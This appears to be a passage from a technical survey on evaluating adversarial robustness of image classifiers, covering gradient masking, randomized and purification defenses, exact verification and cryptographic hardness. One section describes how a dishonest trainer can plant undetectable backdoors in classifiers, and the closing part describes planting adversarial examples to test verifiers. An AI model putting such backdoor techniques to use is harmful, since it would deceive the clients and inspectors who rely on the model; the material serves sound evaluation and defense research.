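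Athalye and colleagues identified this kind of overfitting in the published evaluation of a defense that randomly resizes images, and they broke the defense by drawing new sizes at every step of the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues compare a randomized defense to an infinite collection of models, where an attack on some of the models has to transfer to the others even though the attacker has white-box access.

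Fixing the randomness is still a good diagnostic. Carlini and colleagues recommend freezing it at a single value and confirming that the attack succeeds before turning the randomness back on. If the attack fails while the randomness is frozen, something else is causing the failure.

### What counts as success

A noisy gradient affects the quality of the adversarial example an attacker finds. Scoring that example is a separate problem, because a randomized model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes several rules for combining many runs into one answer, including a majority vote and a strict rule that rejects the input unless every run agrees. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters for an image that the model misclassifies with a fixed probability on each independent run.

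| Chance of error per run | Wrong at least once in 10 | Wrong in at least 6 of 10 | Wrong in all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.6% | 1 in 10 million |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 95% | Nearly 100% | 99.99% | 60% |

The 89% figure comes from resubmitting the same image. If the model is right 80% of the time, it is right ten times in a row with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, so an attacker who submits the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 0.893. The attacker needs no gradient and no further optimization. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a defense that reuses the same random choice for every run. Of 100 such images, about 20 would fool that defense, and resubmitting the other 80 would never work. With fresh randomness on each run, about 89 would succeed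 within ten tries. Lucas and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a defense that takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image. Its accuracy fell as the number of tries rose, while the accuracy of the version with fixed noise stayed level.

An evaluator who uses this rule should also apply it to unaltered images. A model that randomly misclassifies a clean photograph 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs, and those errors should not count as successful attacks.

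For two randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues also reported results under a strict rule that counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. This rule makes success harder to achieve, so the near-total success they still reported is strong evidence that the defenses fail. When a defender uses such a rule, it weakens the evidence for robustness, because an example that fools the model 60% of the time would almost always count as a failed attack.

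The rule also affects when an attack should stop. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, which is sensible if the model is deterministic. If the model is random, the first error may be due to chance. An image with a 2% chance of error per run has an 87% chance of producing at least one error in 100 runs. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a defense that applies random image transformations. Accuracy was 77.34% when they counted any error during the attack, but 85.46% when they ran the finished images again with fresh randomness. Their own attack, which aimed for a high average loss, was far stronger.

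Too few scoring runs also make the result unstable. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) repeated an experiment three times on the same 60 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run per image and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

Even with a perfect gradient, an attacker who maximizes the average loss can choose the weaker perturbation. Suppose a defense picks one of two models at random. One perturbation gives losses of 10 and 0.1 on the two models, and another gives 1 and 1. With two classes, a cross-entropy loss above about 0.69 means a wrong answer, so the first perturbation fools one model and the second fools both. The attacker still chooses the first because its average loss is higher, 5.05 against 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that attacking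 the expected loss had made defenses of this type look more robust than they were.

### A product of a hundred derivatives

A purification defense passes an image through a generative model many times before classifying it. If pass $t$ turns $x_t$ into $x_{t+1}$, the chain rule gives the gradient at the original image as

$$\nabla_{x_0} L = J_0^{\top} J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{T-1}^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_T} L$$

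where the Jacobian $J_t$ holds the derivative of every output of pass $t$ with respect to every input. With a single pixel, each Jacobian is just a number. If every pass has a derivative of 0.9, a hundred of them give $0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$. If every pass has a derivative of 1.1, they give $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}781$.

The small product doesn't by itself stop PGD, because its sign survives. At 0.9 per pass, 32-bit arithmetic doesn't round the product to zero until about 980 passes. The large product causes trouble much sooner. At a slope of 13,781, one step of 2/255 would change the output by 108, but a pixel's range is only 1. The slope therefore can't hold for even a hundredth of the step, and beyond that distance the attacker can't rely on the gradient.

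### Two basins

Real defenses don't have the same derivative at every pass. A simple purifier shows what can happen when the derivative changes along the way:

$$x \to x + 0.1\,(x - x^3)$$

As this step is repeated, every starting value between 0 and 1 climbs toward 1, every value between −1 and 0 falls toward −1, and 0, the boundary between the two ranges, stays where it is. Suppose the classifier answers "light" if the final value is positive and "dark" if it is negative.

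If $x$ starts at 0.02, it equals 1 to fifteen decimal places after 200 steps. Each step multiplies the derivative by $1.1 - 0.3x^2$, which is about 1.1 when $x$ is near 0 and 0.8 when $x$ is near 1. The derivative grows to about 20 over the first 38 steps, while $x$ is climbing, and then shrinks by about a fifth at every step, reaching about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ after 200 steps.

That number is correct, and the output is indeed locally insensitive. Lowering the start from 0.02 to 0.019 changes the output by roughly $10^{-17}$, too little to show up even in 64-bit arithmetic. But lowering it by 0.02 reaches the boundary, and lowering it by 0.03, still within a budget of 8/255, changes the output to −1. The function is almost perfectly flat on both sides of the boundary, but at the boundary itself the derivative is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million.

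For comparison, if we start at 0.5, the derivative after 200 steps is even smaller, about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. Here the model really is robust, because the boundary is 0.5 away. Both derivatives are practically zero, and neither shows how far away the boundary is.

An attacker with the exact derivative can still succeed from a starting point of 0.02. Every factor in the product is positive, so the derivative has the correct sign, and PGD with steps of 2/255 moves the input to about 0.012, 0.004 and then −0.004, crossing the boundary on the third step. But the derivative is so small that almost any error can outweigh it. In 32-bit arithmetic the product rounds to zero after a little over 520 steps of the computation, and an approximation that is off by $10^{-10}$ can reverse the sign.

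### The memory problem

Computing the exact gradient of a long chain takes a lot of memory. The computer multiplies the Jacobians from the output backward, and each Jacobian depends on the values inside the network at that step. Standard software stores these values until it needs them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. When Du and colleagues attacked a single small image on a 16 GB graphics processor, the computation no longer fit in memory after 150 steps. The defense they wanted to test uses 1,500. If 150 steps roughly fill the memory, 1,500 would need about 160 GB for one image and one random draw.

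The alternative is to keep only the image at each step and recompute everything else during the backward pass. A 32-by-32 color image takes about 12 kilobytes, so 1,500 of them need only 18 megabytes. Du and colleagues found that this kept memory use on the graphics processor constant and roughly doubled the running time. Running time is then the main constraint. With 100 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 1,500 purification steps per draw, attacking one image takes three million purification steps, not counting the backward passes. Athalye and colleagues argue that an evaluation shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power, since making a defense slower to attack doesn't make it more robust.

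Evaluators have often saved memory and time by approximating the gradient instead. They differentiate through fewer passes than the defense runs, estimate the backward pass with a separate equation (the adjoint method), or use BPDA and treat the whole purifier as the identity function. Even if each pass changes the image very little, the small errors from treating it as the identity add up over a long chain. Suppose that each Jacobian turns the gradient by 0.06 degrees in the same direction. The error is then only about 0.1% at each pass, but after 1,500 passes the approximate gradient is at right angles to the true one.

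*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposed the 1,500-step defense, reported a robust accuracy of 54.9% against BPDA with averaging over draws, which it called the strongest known attack on defenses of this kind. Du and colleagues trained a version of the defense with a smoother network and attacked it using both BPDA's approximate gradient and the exact gradient. With the same images and budget, robust accuracy was 49.8% under the approximate gradient and 6.08% under the exact one. The model was the same in both tests, so almost all of its apparent robustness came from the approximation.

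The result doesn't apply directly to the original defense, where each purification step follows the slope of a network built from linear pieces. That slope is constant within each piece, so the Jacobian of a step is exactly the identity almost everywhere, and the exact gradient is the same as the BPDA one. All the useful information is in the jumps in slope between pieces, which derivatives don't capture. The smooth version's failure makes it likely that the original is just as weak, but showing this would require an attack that doesn't rely on the original's own gradient, such as transferring the examples that broke the smooth version.

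## What theory says a failed attack can and cannot show

An adversarial example proves that a model is vulnerable, and anyone can check this by running the model on it once. A failed search supports a claim of robustness only if the search would have found an adversarial example if one existed, and gradient masking makes this condition fail.

A failed attack is at best evidence of robustness, because evaluators can rarely be certain that the attack would have succeeded on a vulnerable model. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 50% chance of being robust, and let $q$ be the chance that the attack succeeds if the model is vulnerable. After the attack fails, the probability that the model is robust is $1/(2-q)$. That is 95% if $q$ is 0.95, but only 51% if masking has reduced $q$ to 0.05. A 50% starting probability is also generous, since Carlini and colleagues write that other researchers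 quickly refute most papers that propose a defense. If the evaluator starts at 10% instead, the two probabilities fall to 69% and 10%.

Running more attacks gives better evidence of robustness only if the attacks can fail for different reasons. Five independent attacks that each have a 50% chance of breaking a vulnerable model would all fail about 3% of the time. If all five follow the same useless gradient, the last four add almost no evidence.

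### The risk an attack measures

Uesato and colleagues treat the loss measured under an attack as a surrogate for the true adversarial risk. The true risk is higher, by an amount they call the model's obscurity to that attack. Tuning a defense to lower the measured loss can make the model more robust or only more obscure, and the measured loss alone does not show which has happened.

Nobody can compute obscurity directly, because it depends on the unknown worst-case loss. A stronger attack gives only a lower bound on it. But Uesato and colleagues argue that an evaluator can often predict it from the design by asking whether the attack would have found adversarial inputs if the model had any. A transfer attack may miss them because it raises the loss of a different model, and PGD may miss them if the defense has discrete steps or vanishing gradients.

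Uesato and colleagues tested this reasoning on five published defenses. They expected high obscurity in four, and attacks better suited to those four reduced accuracy from between 15% and 75% to 10% or less. They did not expect high obscurity in the fifth, a network trained on PGD examples. SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of points in random directions, fooled that network on only 0.2% of the images where PGD had failed. Five correct predictions are encouraging, although the researchers picked the defenses partly to illustrate their argument. The last result is also the weakest kind of support, because two attacks simply failed on the same images, and the researchers call it far from conclusive.

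### What the gradient would have to come with

To turn a gradient into a guarantee about a whole budget, an evaluator also needs to know how fast the gradient can change.

Let $m$ be the true class's lead over a rival, measured in raw scores, and $g$ the size of the lead's gradient at the original input. Let $K$ be a bound on the curvature, meaning the rate at which the gradient changes with distance, that holds everywhere within the budget. After a move of length $t$, the gradient's size is at most $g + Kt$. Adding up these slopes along a move of length $r$, the lead can fall by at most $gr + Kr^2/2$. The model is therefore safe up to the distance at which this equals the lead:

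$$gr + \frac{Kr^2}{2} = m, \qquad r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Km}}{K}$$

Weng and colleagues proved this as a formal guarantee for classifiers with smooth second derivatives. The safe radius can't extend beyond the region where $K$ holds. (If the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, $g$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and $K$ needs a matching definition.)

When the gradient is zero, the formula reduces to $r = \sqrt{2m/K}$. With a lead of 1, a curvature bound of $K = 200$ gives a safe radius of 0.1, and a bound of 20,000 gives 0.01. To cover a budget of 8/255, $K$ must be about 2,030 or less. The formula can't be improved without more information, because a lead that falls as $m - Kt^2/2$ has zero gradient at the start and reaches zero at exactly this distance. An evaluator who knows only that the gradient is zero can't rule out an adversarial example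 at any distance, however small.

For a fixed $K$, a smaller gradient means a larger safe radius, so a small gradient is evidence of robustness if the curvature is also small. The one-pixel models from the earlier calculations show how much this condition matters. The "two basins" purifier pushes inputs toward 1 or −1, and the ripple classifier has a slope that misleads PGD.

| Model and input | Lead | Gradient | Curvature bound | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
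|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two basins, 0.5 | 1 | $5 \times 10^{-19}$ | Nearly 0 | The whole budget, 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Two basins, 0.02 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ | At least $9 \times 10^{9}$ | At most 0.000015 | 0.02 |
| Ripple, 0.58 | 0.4 | 80 | 100,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0165 |

The first two inputs have practically the same gradient, but the curvature bound distinguishes them. Measuring the curvature at the input wouldn't have been enough, because it is also close to zero at 0.02. The steep part lies at the boundary, so the evaluator needs to know about the region that the attack failed to reach. The last two rows also show that the guarantee can be far too cautious. The guarantee covers the ripple classifier only up to 0.0021, but the nearest adversarial input is about eight times farther away.

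The formula doesn't apply to networks made of ReLUs, the common units that output $\max(0, x)$, because these networks have zero curvature almost everywhere and their gradients jump where two linear pieces meet. The evaluator can instead use $L_{\max}$, the largest size the gradient reaches anywhere in the budget, which gives a safe radius of $m/L_{\max}$.

### The CLEVER dispute

The CLEVER score is an attempt to get this second guarantee by sampling. It computes gradients at many random points around the input, keeps the largest from each batch, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima. The upper limit of the fitted distribution is the estimate of $L_{\max}$. Dividing the lead by this estimate gives an estimated safe radius.

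Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." An attack tends to overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and CLEVER was supposed to err by underestimating it. But if masking makes the sampled gradients too small, the estimate of $L_{\max}$ is too small and the radius too large, which is the same error an attack makes. Goodfellow's staircase example, with jumps or with steep ramps, was meant to prove this.

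Sampling is more likely to hit a ramp in an image than in a one-pixel example. Weng and colleagues tested 200 batches of 1,024 sampled points. For a 32-by-32 color image, that is about 630 million pixel values, so at least one would probably land on a ramp unless ramps covered less than about a billionth of the range. With 255 steps, ramps that narrow would fit between neighboring 32-bit numbers for most pixel values, and the computer would treat them as jumps. Goodfellow's point about computer arithmetic is therefore the stronger half of the objection.

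Weng and colleagues answered that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using raw scores, and that its random sampling is likely to reach beyond a small region of masked gradients around the image. They handled non-differentiable steps with BPDA, reasoning that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input.

Each answer addresses a particular cause of masking, but none makes the estimate a bound. Random sampling can easily miss a small steep region. If the region fills a millionth of the budget's volume, all 204,800 samples miss it 81% of the time, and regions around an image can be far smaller. A box half as wide as the budget in each of 3,072 directions fills only $2^{-3072}$ of its volume. The fitted distribution can't correct for this if nothing in the samples reflects the steep region.

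BPDA can make the score wrong too. In the earlier rounding example, the pixel at 0.58 has a lead of 1 and the smooth stand-in has a slope of 20, which gives a safe radius of 0.05, but the nearest adversarial input is 0.02 away. An attacker can still use the stand-in because they can test each candidate on the real model. A safe radius calculated for the stand-in, however, may not hold for the real model. The error is small for a staircase with 255 steps, but with the 3-bit rounding that Weng and colleagues tested, a tiny change to a pixel near the edge of a step can move its rounded value by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

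The same paper extended CLEVER by estimating $K$ from samples and using the curvature formula. On a seven-layer network with smooth activations, the average score for a randomly chosen target class was 0.049 with the original method and 0.036 with the new one. The CW attack needed an average change of 0.264. A valid lower bound would fall below the attack's distance, as both scores do, but the comparison can't confirm that the bound is valid. The true distance might be smaller than both the score and the attack's distance, and masking would make the attack's distance too large. The new formula is proven for the true maximum curvature, but the score uses an estimate of that maximum.

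### Why exact answers are expensive

For a ReLU network, we can in principle calculate whether an adversarial example exists. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and it is easy to check for an adversarial example. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

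Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method can avoid this kind of explosion in every case, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. They considered the question of whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, which includes the search for an adversarial example. The question belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed input by running it through the network. They then showed how to translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

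$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

This is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. To complete the translation, we add up the $y$ values and require the total to equal the number of clauses. A fast method for the network question would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

The proof by Katz and colleagues had a gap. Network inputs can be fractions, and they tried to exclude these by computing $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ and requiring a result between 0 and $\epsilon$ (here a very small number, unrelated to the budget). But $x = 0.5$ gives 0, which is allowed, and setting every input to 0.5 satisfies every clause. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired this step and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*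 (2022) proved hardness for networks that use only ReLUs.

The theorem makes the asymmetry from the start of this section precise. If a network is vulnerable, an adversarial example is a short proof of it. For the general question, most computer scientists believe that some "no such input" answers have no equally short proof. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, including robustness around certain inputs. Their method doesn't follow the loss gradient, so masking can't distort its results. On small networks, researchers can use such exact answers to measure how much attacks miss.

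### Adversarial examples that no efficient search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) constructed models for which a failed attack is guaranteed to be uninformative. In their scenario, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. No efficient inspector can tell the model from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

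| Backdoor | Models it applies to | What the inspector can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | All weights and training data | Finding a clique hidden in a random graph is hard |

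The signature version works with any classifier. In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The company adds a checker that reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. In a 32-by-32 color image, the last bits of the pixel values give 3,072 bits of space, enough for a common 512-bit signature, and changing a last bit moves a pixel value by only 1/255 of its range.

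An attacker who runs PGD on this model sees only the original classifier's loss, because an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone who has the model's full description, including its weights, can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. If the original is robust, every input now has an adversarial example, but every efficient attack fails. Someone who inspects the model may still notice the signature checker, so this version hides the backdoor's existence only from people who can't look inside.

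The cosine version also hides the backdoor's existence. The network computes $\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i))\right)$. An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the network's answer. The dishonest trainer can run the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

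A robustness certifier that never approves a vulnerable model must reject every backdoored network. If it is also efficient, it cannot regularly approve honest networks at the distances where the backdoor works, because doing so would let it tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box constructions cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An ordinary attack may therefore succeed against these networks without revealing anything about the backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implemented the signature version for image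 classifiers, which required considerable computation, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented the cosine version.

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling their backdoored networks from honest ones. The backdoor produces two distant inputs with unusually similar outputs, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that honest networks of this type contain such pairs and that no efficient algorithm can find them. Hard-to-find failures can therefore exist without anyone planting them, though this doesn't show that ordinary networks contain hidden adversarial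 examples within a small perturbation budget.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change the backdoor needs, two nearby inputs get almost the same average, whatever the model contains. Too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an adversary who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. Within those limits, the guarantee follows from the averaging, so it doesn't depend on an attack having failed.

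### Hard to find as a kind of security

The signature backdoor also suggests an argument for masking. If finding the adversarial examples takes more computing power than any attacker has, perhaps it doesn't matter that they exist. People rely on encryption for the same reason. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break almost every encryption scheme in use, but no real attacker has that power.

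Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) made the best case for this position in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, by constructing a classification task where it is true. They start with any task and any vulnerable classifier for it, then attach to each input $x$ a signature $\sigma$ and the public key needed to check it. The new classifier reports tampering if the signature is invalid and otherwise classifies $x$ as before.

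An attacker who changes $x$ needs a new valid signature, which they can't efficiently forge. Garg and colleagues also encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so an attacker who wanted to sign the altered input with their own key pair would have to change more of the input than the budget allows. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find the short signature by trying every possibility. The classifier's error rate under efficient attacks is thus no higher than the original's on unaltered inputs (apart from a negligible term), while an unlimited attacker does at least as well as before. A second construction, which always outputs a label, has an error rate of almost zero under efficient attacks and about one half under unlimited ones.

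Garg and colleagues present this as a proof that such tasks exist and leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. The protection also depends heavily on how much of the input an attacker can change. An attacker who can replace all of it can make a new key and sign whatever they like.

Computational hardness can also hinder the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists but a broad class of learning algorithms can't find it efficiently. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues proved a stronger result under a standard cryptographic assumption.

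Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that every learnable classification task has an attack that fools every defender with a much smaller computing budget, a defense that withstands or detects every attacker with a much smaller budget, or both. "Much smaller" means less than roughly the square root of the other side's budget, so a defender who uses $10^{12}$ operations is protected only against attackers who use fewer than about a million. This is weak protection by the standards of cryptography, where doubling the length of a key adds little work for the defender and roughly squares the work of guessing it. For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, the paper constructs a case just below the square-root gap where neither the attack nor the defense exists.

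### Proofs of hardness and records of failure

Garg and colleagues showed how to convert any efficient attack on their classifier into an efficient way of forging signatures. Their robustness claim therefore covers efficient attacks that nobody has invented yet, and every failed attempt to forge signatures has indirectly tested it. A masked model comes with no such reduction, so failed attacks on it are evidence only about the attacks that were tried.

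NP-completeness means only that some networks are hard to analyze, whereas a defender needs attacks to fail on almost every input to their own network. Garg and colleagues proved that a real gap between what efficient and computationally unlimited attackers can achieve, on a task whose inputs are easy to sample, would yield a source of puzzles that almost always have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve. A defender who admits that adversarial examples exist but says that nobody can find them is, in effect, claiming to have such a source. There is no reason to think that rounding pixel values provides one. A smooth approximation was enough to break the one-pixel example, but a signature checker has no overall trend for an approximation to follow.

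Making each attack slower is also different from making attacks infeasible. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required by PixelDefend, a purification defense, is itself a form of obscurity, since a longer search might find more adversarial examples. But the defender has to run the purification too. If it takes ten times longer, both sides need ten times more computation and the ratio stays the same. Randomness doesn't provide the missing secret either, because a white-box attacker can sample a defense's random choices but not a signing key.

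Cryptographic assumptions can also fail, and AI has recently found some weaknesses. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes a new quantum method against two widely used encryption standards based on structured lattices. The method would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, and a review panel found no improvement against less structured lattices. The cosine backdoor relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so this discovery doesn't appear to weaken it. The HAWK attack would weaken a classifier protected by HAWK signatures, but the classifier's owner would know which assumption had failed and could switch to another signature scheme.

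## Tests with known answers: exact verification and built-in adversarial examples

To measure how much an attack misses, an evaluator needs a model whose adversarial examples are already known. Some researchers use a network small enough that a program can determine whether each image has an adversarial example. Others modify a network so that every image is certain to have one nearby.

### How a verifier settles the question

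Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They build the list in four steps:

1. Each pixel may take any valid value within $\epsilon$ of its original value.
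2. Each linear layer of the network contributes its own equations unchanged.
3. For each ReLU, $y = \max(0, x)$, the program works out the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $u$ that $x$ can take within the budget. If $l \ge 0$ the unit is always active, and if $u \le 0$ it is always inactive, so it is linear either way. Any other ReLU gets a switch $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities: $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$, $y \le ua$ and $y \le x - l(1-a)$. Setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $y = x$.
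4. The last condition is that some other class scores higher than the true one.

Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves there is no solution, the model is robust on that image to every perturbation within the budget. The solver first allows the switches to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and can add solutions but not remove any. If even this version has no solution, the solver can stop. Otherwise it fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case.

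A one-pixel model shows why masking doesn't affect this method. Suppose the true class's lead is $1 - 100\max(0,\, x - 0.515)$, the pixel starts at 0.50 and the budget is 8/255. The slope at 0.50 is zero, so PGD started there never moves. The ReLU's input can range from −0.046 to 0.016, so the solver considers two cases. With the switch at 0, the lead is always 1. With the switch at 1, the lead falls below zero once $x$ passes 0.525, and the budget allows $x$ to reach 0.531, so the solver returns an adversarial example. With a budget of 0.02, neither case contains an adversarial example, so the model is provably robust.

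Verification is hard in the worst case, but most ReLUs stay either on or off across all allowed perturbations, so the solver doesn't have to consider both cases. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with between 400 and 107,496 ReLUs. One digit classifier had 4,804, of which about 121 on average could switch within a perturbation budget of 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). The solver needed no case-splitting for over 95% of the images, and verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. That network was trained to minimize a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples had about 546 ReLUs that could switch and took 136 seconds per image.

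### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

The table compares accuracy under PGD with the true worst-case accuracy that Tjeng and colleagues computed. The last column is calculated from their figures and excludes images the model got wrong before any attack. "Certified" refers to training on the provable upper limit.

| Network and training | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Worst-case accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
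|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Digits, convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Digits, convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Digits, convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Digits, convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |

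The last row gives a range because the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. None of these networks has a component designed to mask gradients, yet PGD overestimated the robustness of all of them, by nearly ten points in one case.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the digit images by distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD from a single random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the budget $\epsilon$. They explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. In the one-pixel model above, about 26% of the permitted range consists of such points. More restarts would therefore recover some of the misses. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network to keep as many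 of its adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget.

### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

A verifier can also find the closest adversarial example by checking whether one exists within different distance limits. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using a digit classifier with about 20,000 weights and three hidden layers of 24 units. For each of ten images, they searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier label it as each of the nine other digits. They started every search from the result of the CW attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest such change.

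On the ordinary network, 38 of the 90 searches finished. The CW attack's adversarial examples were 0.042 away on average, compared with 0.038 for the nearest ones. On a PGD-trained version, 81 searches finished, and the average distances were 0.211 for CW and 0.193 for the nearest examples. The average gap per search was about 12% on both networks, though some gaps reached 30% or 40%. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest example and the attack settled in a local minimum. Taking random steps first didn't help much. Starting with a small step toward the nearest example did help, but an attacker would have to know where that example was.

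Carlini and colleagues could also check whether PGD training had made the network more robust or had only misled the attack. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both networks, training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. This gain is real because no future attack can find a closer example on those images. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the nearest example was closer after training.

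Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters on digits and on CIFAR-10, and attacked more than 2,200 images from each dataset with seven methods, including PGD, CW and random noise. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any method had found, then computed the true minimum distance with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Together, the attacks overestimated this distance by an average of 4.09% for digits and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was smaller than one step on the 8-bit pixel scale.

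These small errors are compatible with the misses in the table. An attack that overestimates a distance by 4% gives the wrong answer at a budget of 8/255 only if the true distance is between about 7.7/255 and 8/255. The number of images in that range depends on the network. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the cases the verifier couldn't solve to optimality, 12% for digits and 16% for CIFAR-10, and the attacks may have done worse on those.

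Because the errors were regular, Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting an attack's distance with a fitted line and using the corrected distance in place of a certificate. This takes less computation but gives no formal guarantee. They caution that their finding may not apply to other defended models. Masking would be a problem, because an attack that never moves away from the original image gives no distance to correct.

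Exact verification can also handle networks whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. They translated each network into a logic problem and verified it between 338 and 2,441 times faster than an ordinary network with the same architecture. Applying PGD training directly to these networks did not make them verifiably robust, so Jia and Rinard had to change how the training handled gradients.

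### Networks trained to hide their adversarial examples

The gap is largest on networks that researchers trained to have one. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted adversarial examples in 26 small networks to test verifiers. For each of ten random inputs per network, they picked a point almost at the edge of the perturbation budget and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training on PGD examples so that the network would classify the other points around the input correctly. The training required the wrong class to win by only a tiny margin, because a larger margin made the planted point easier for attacks to find.

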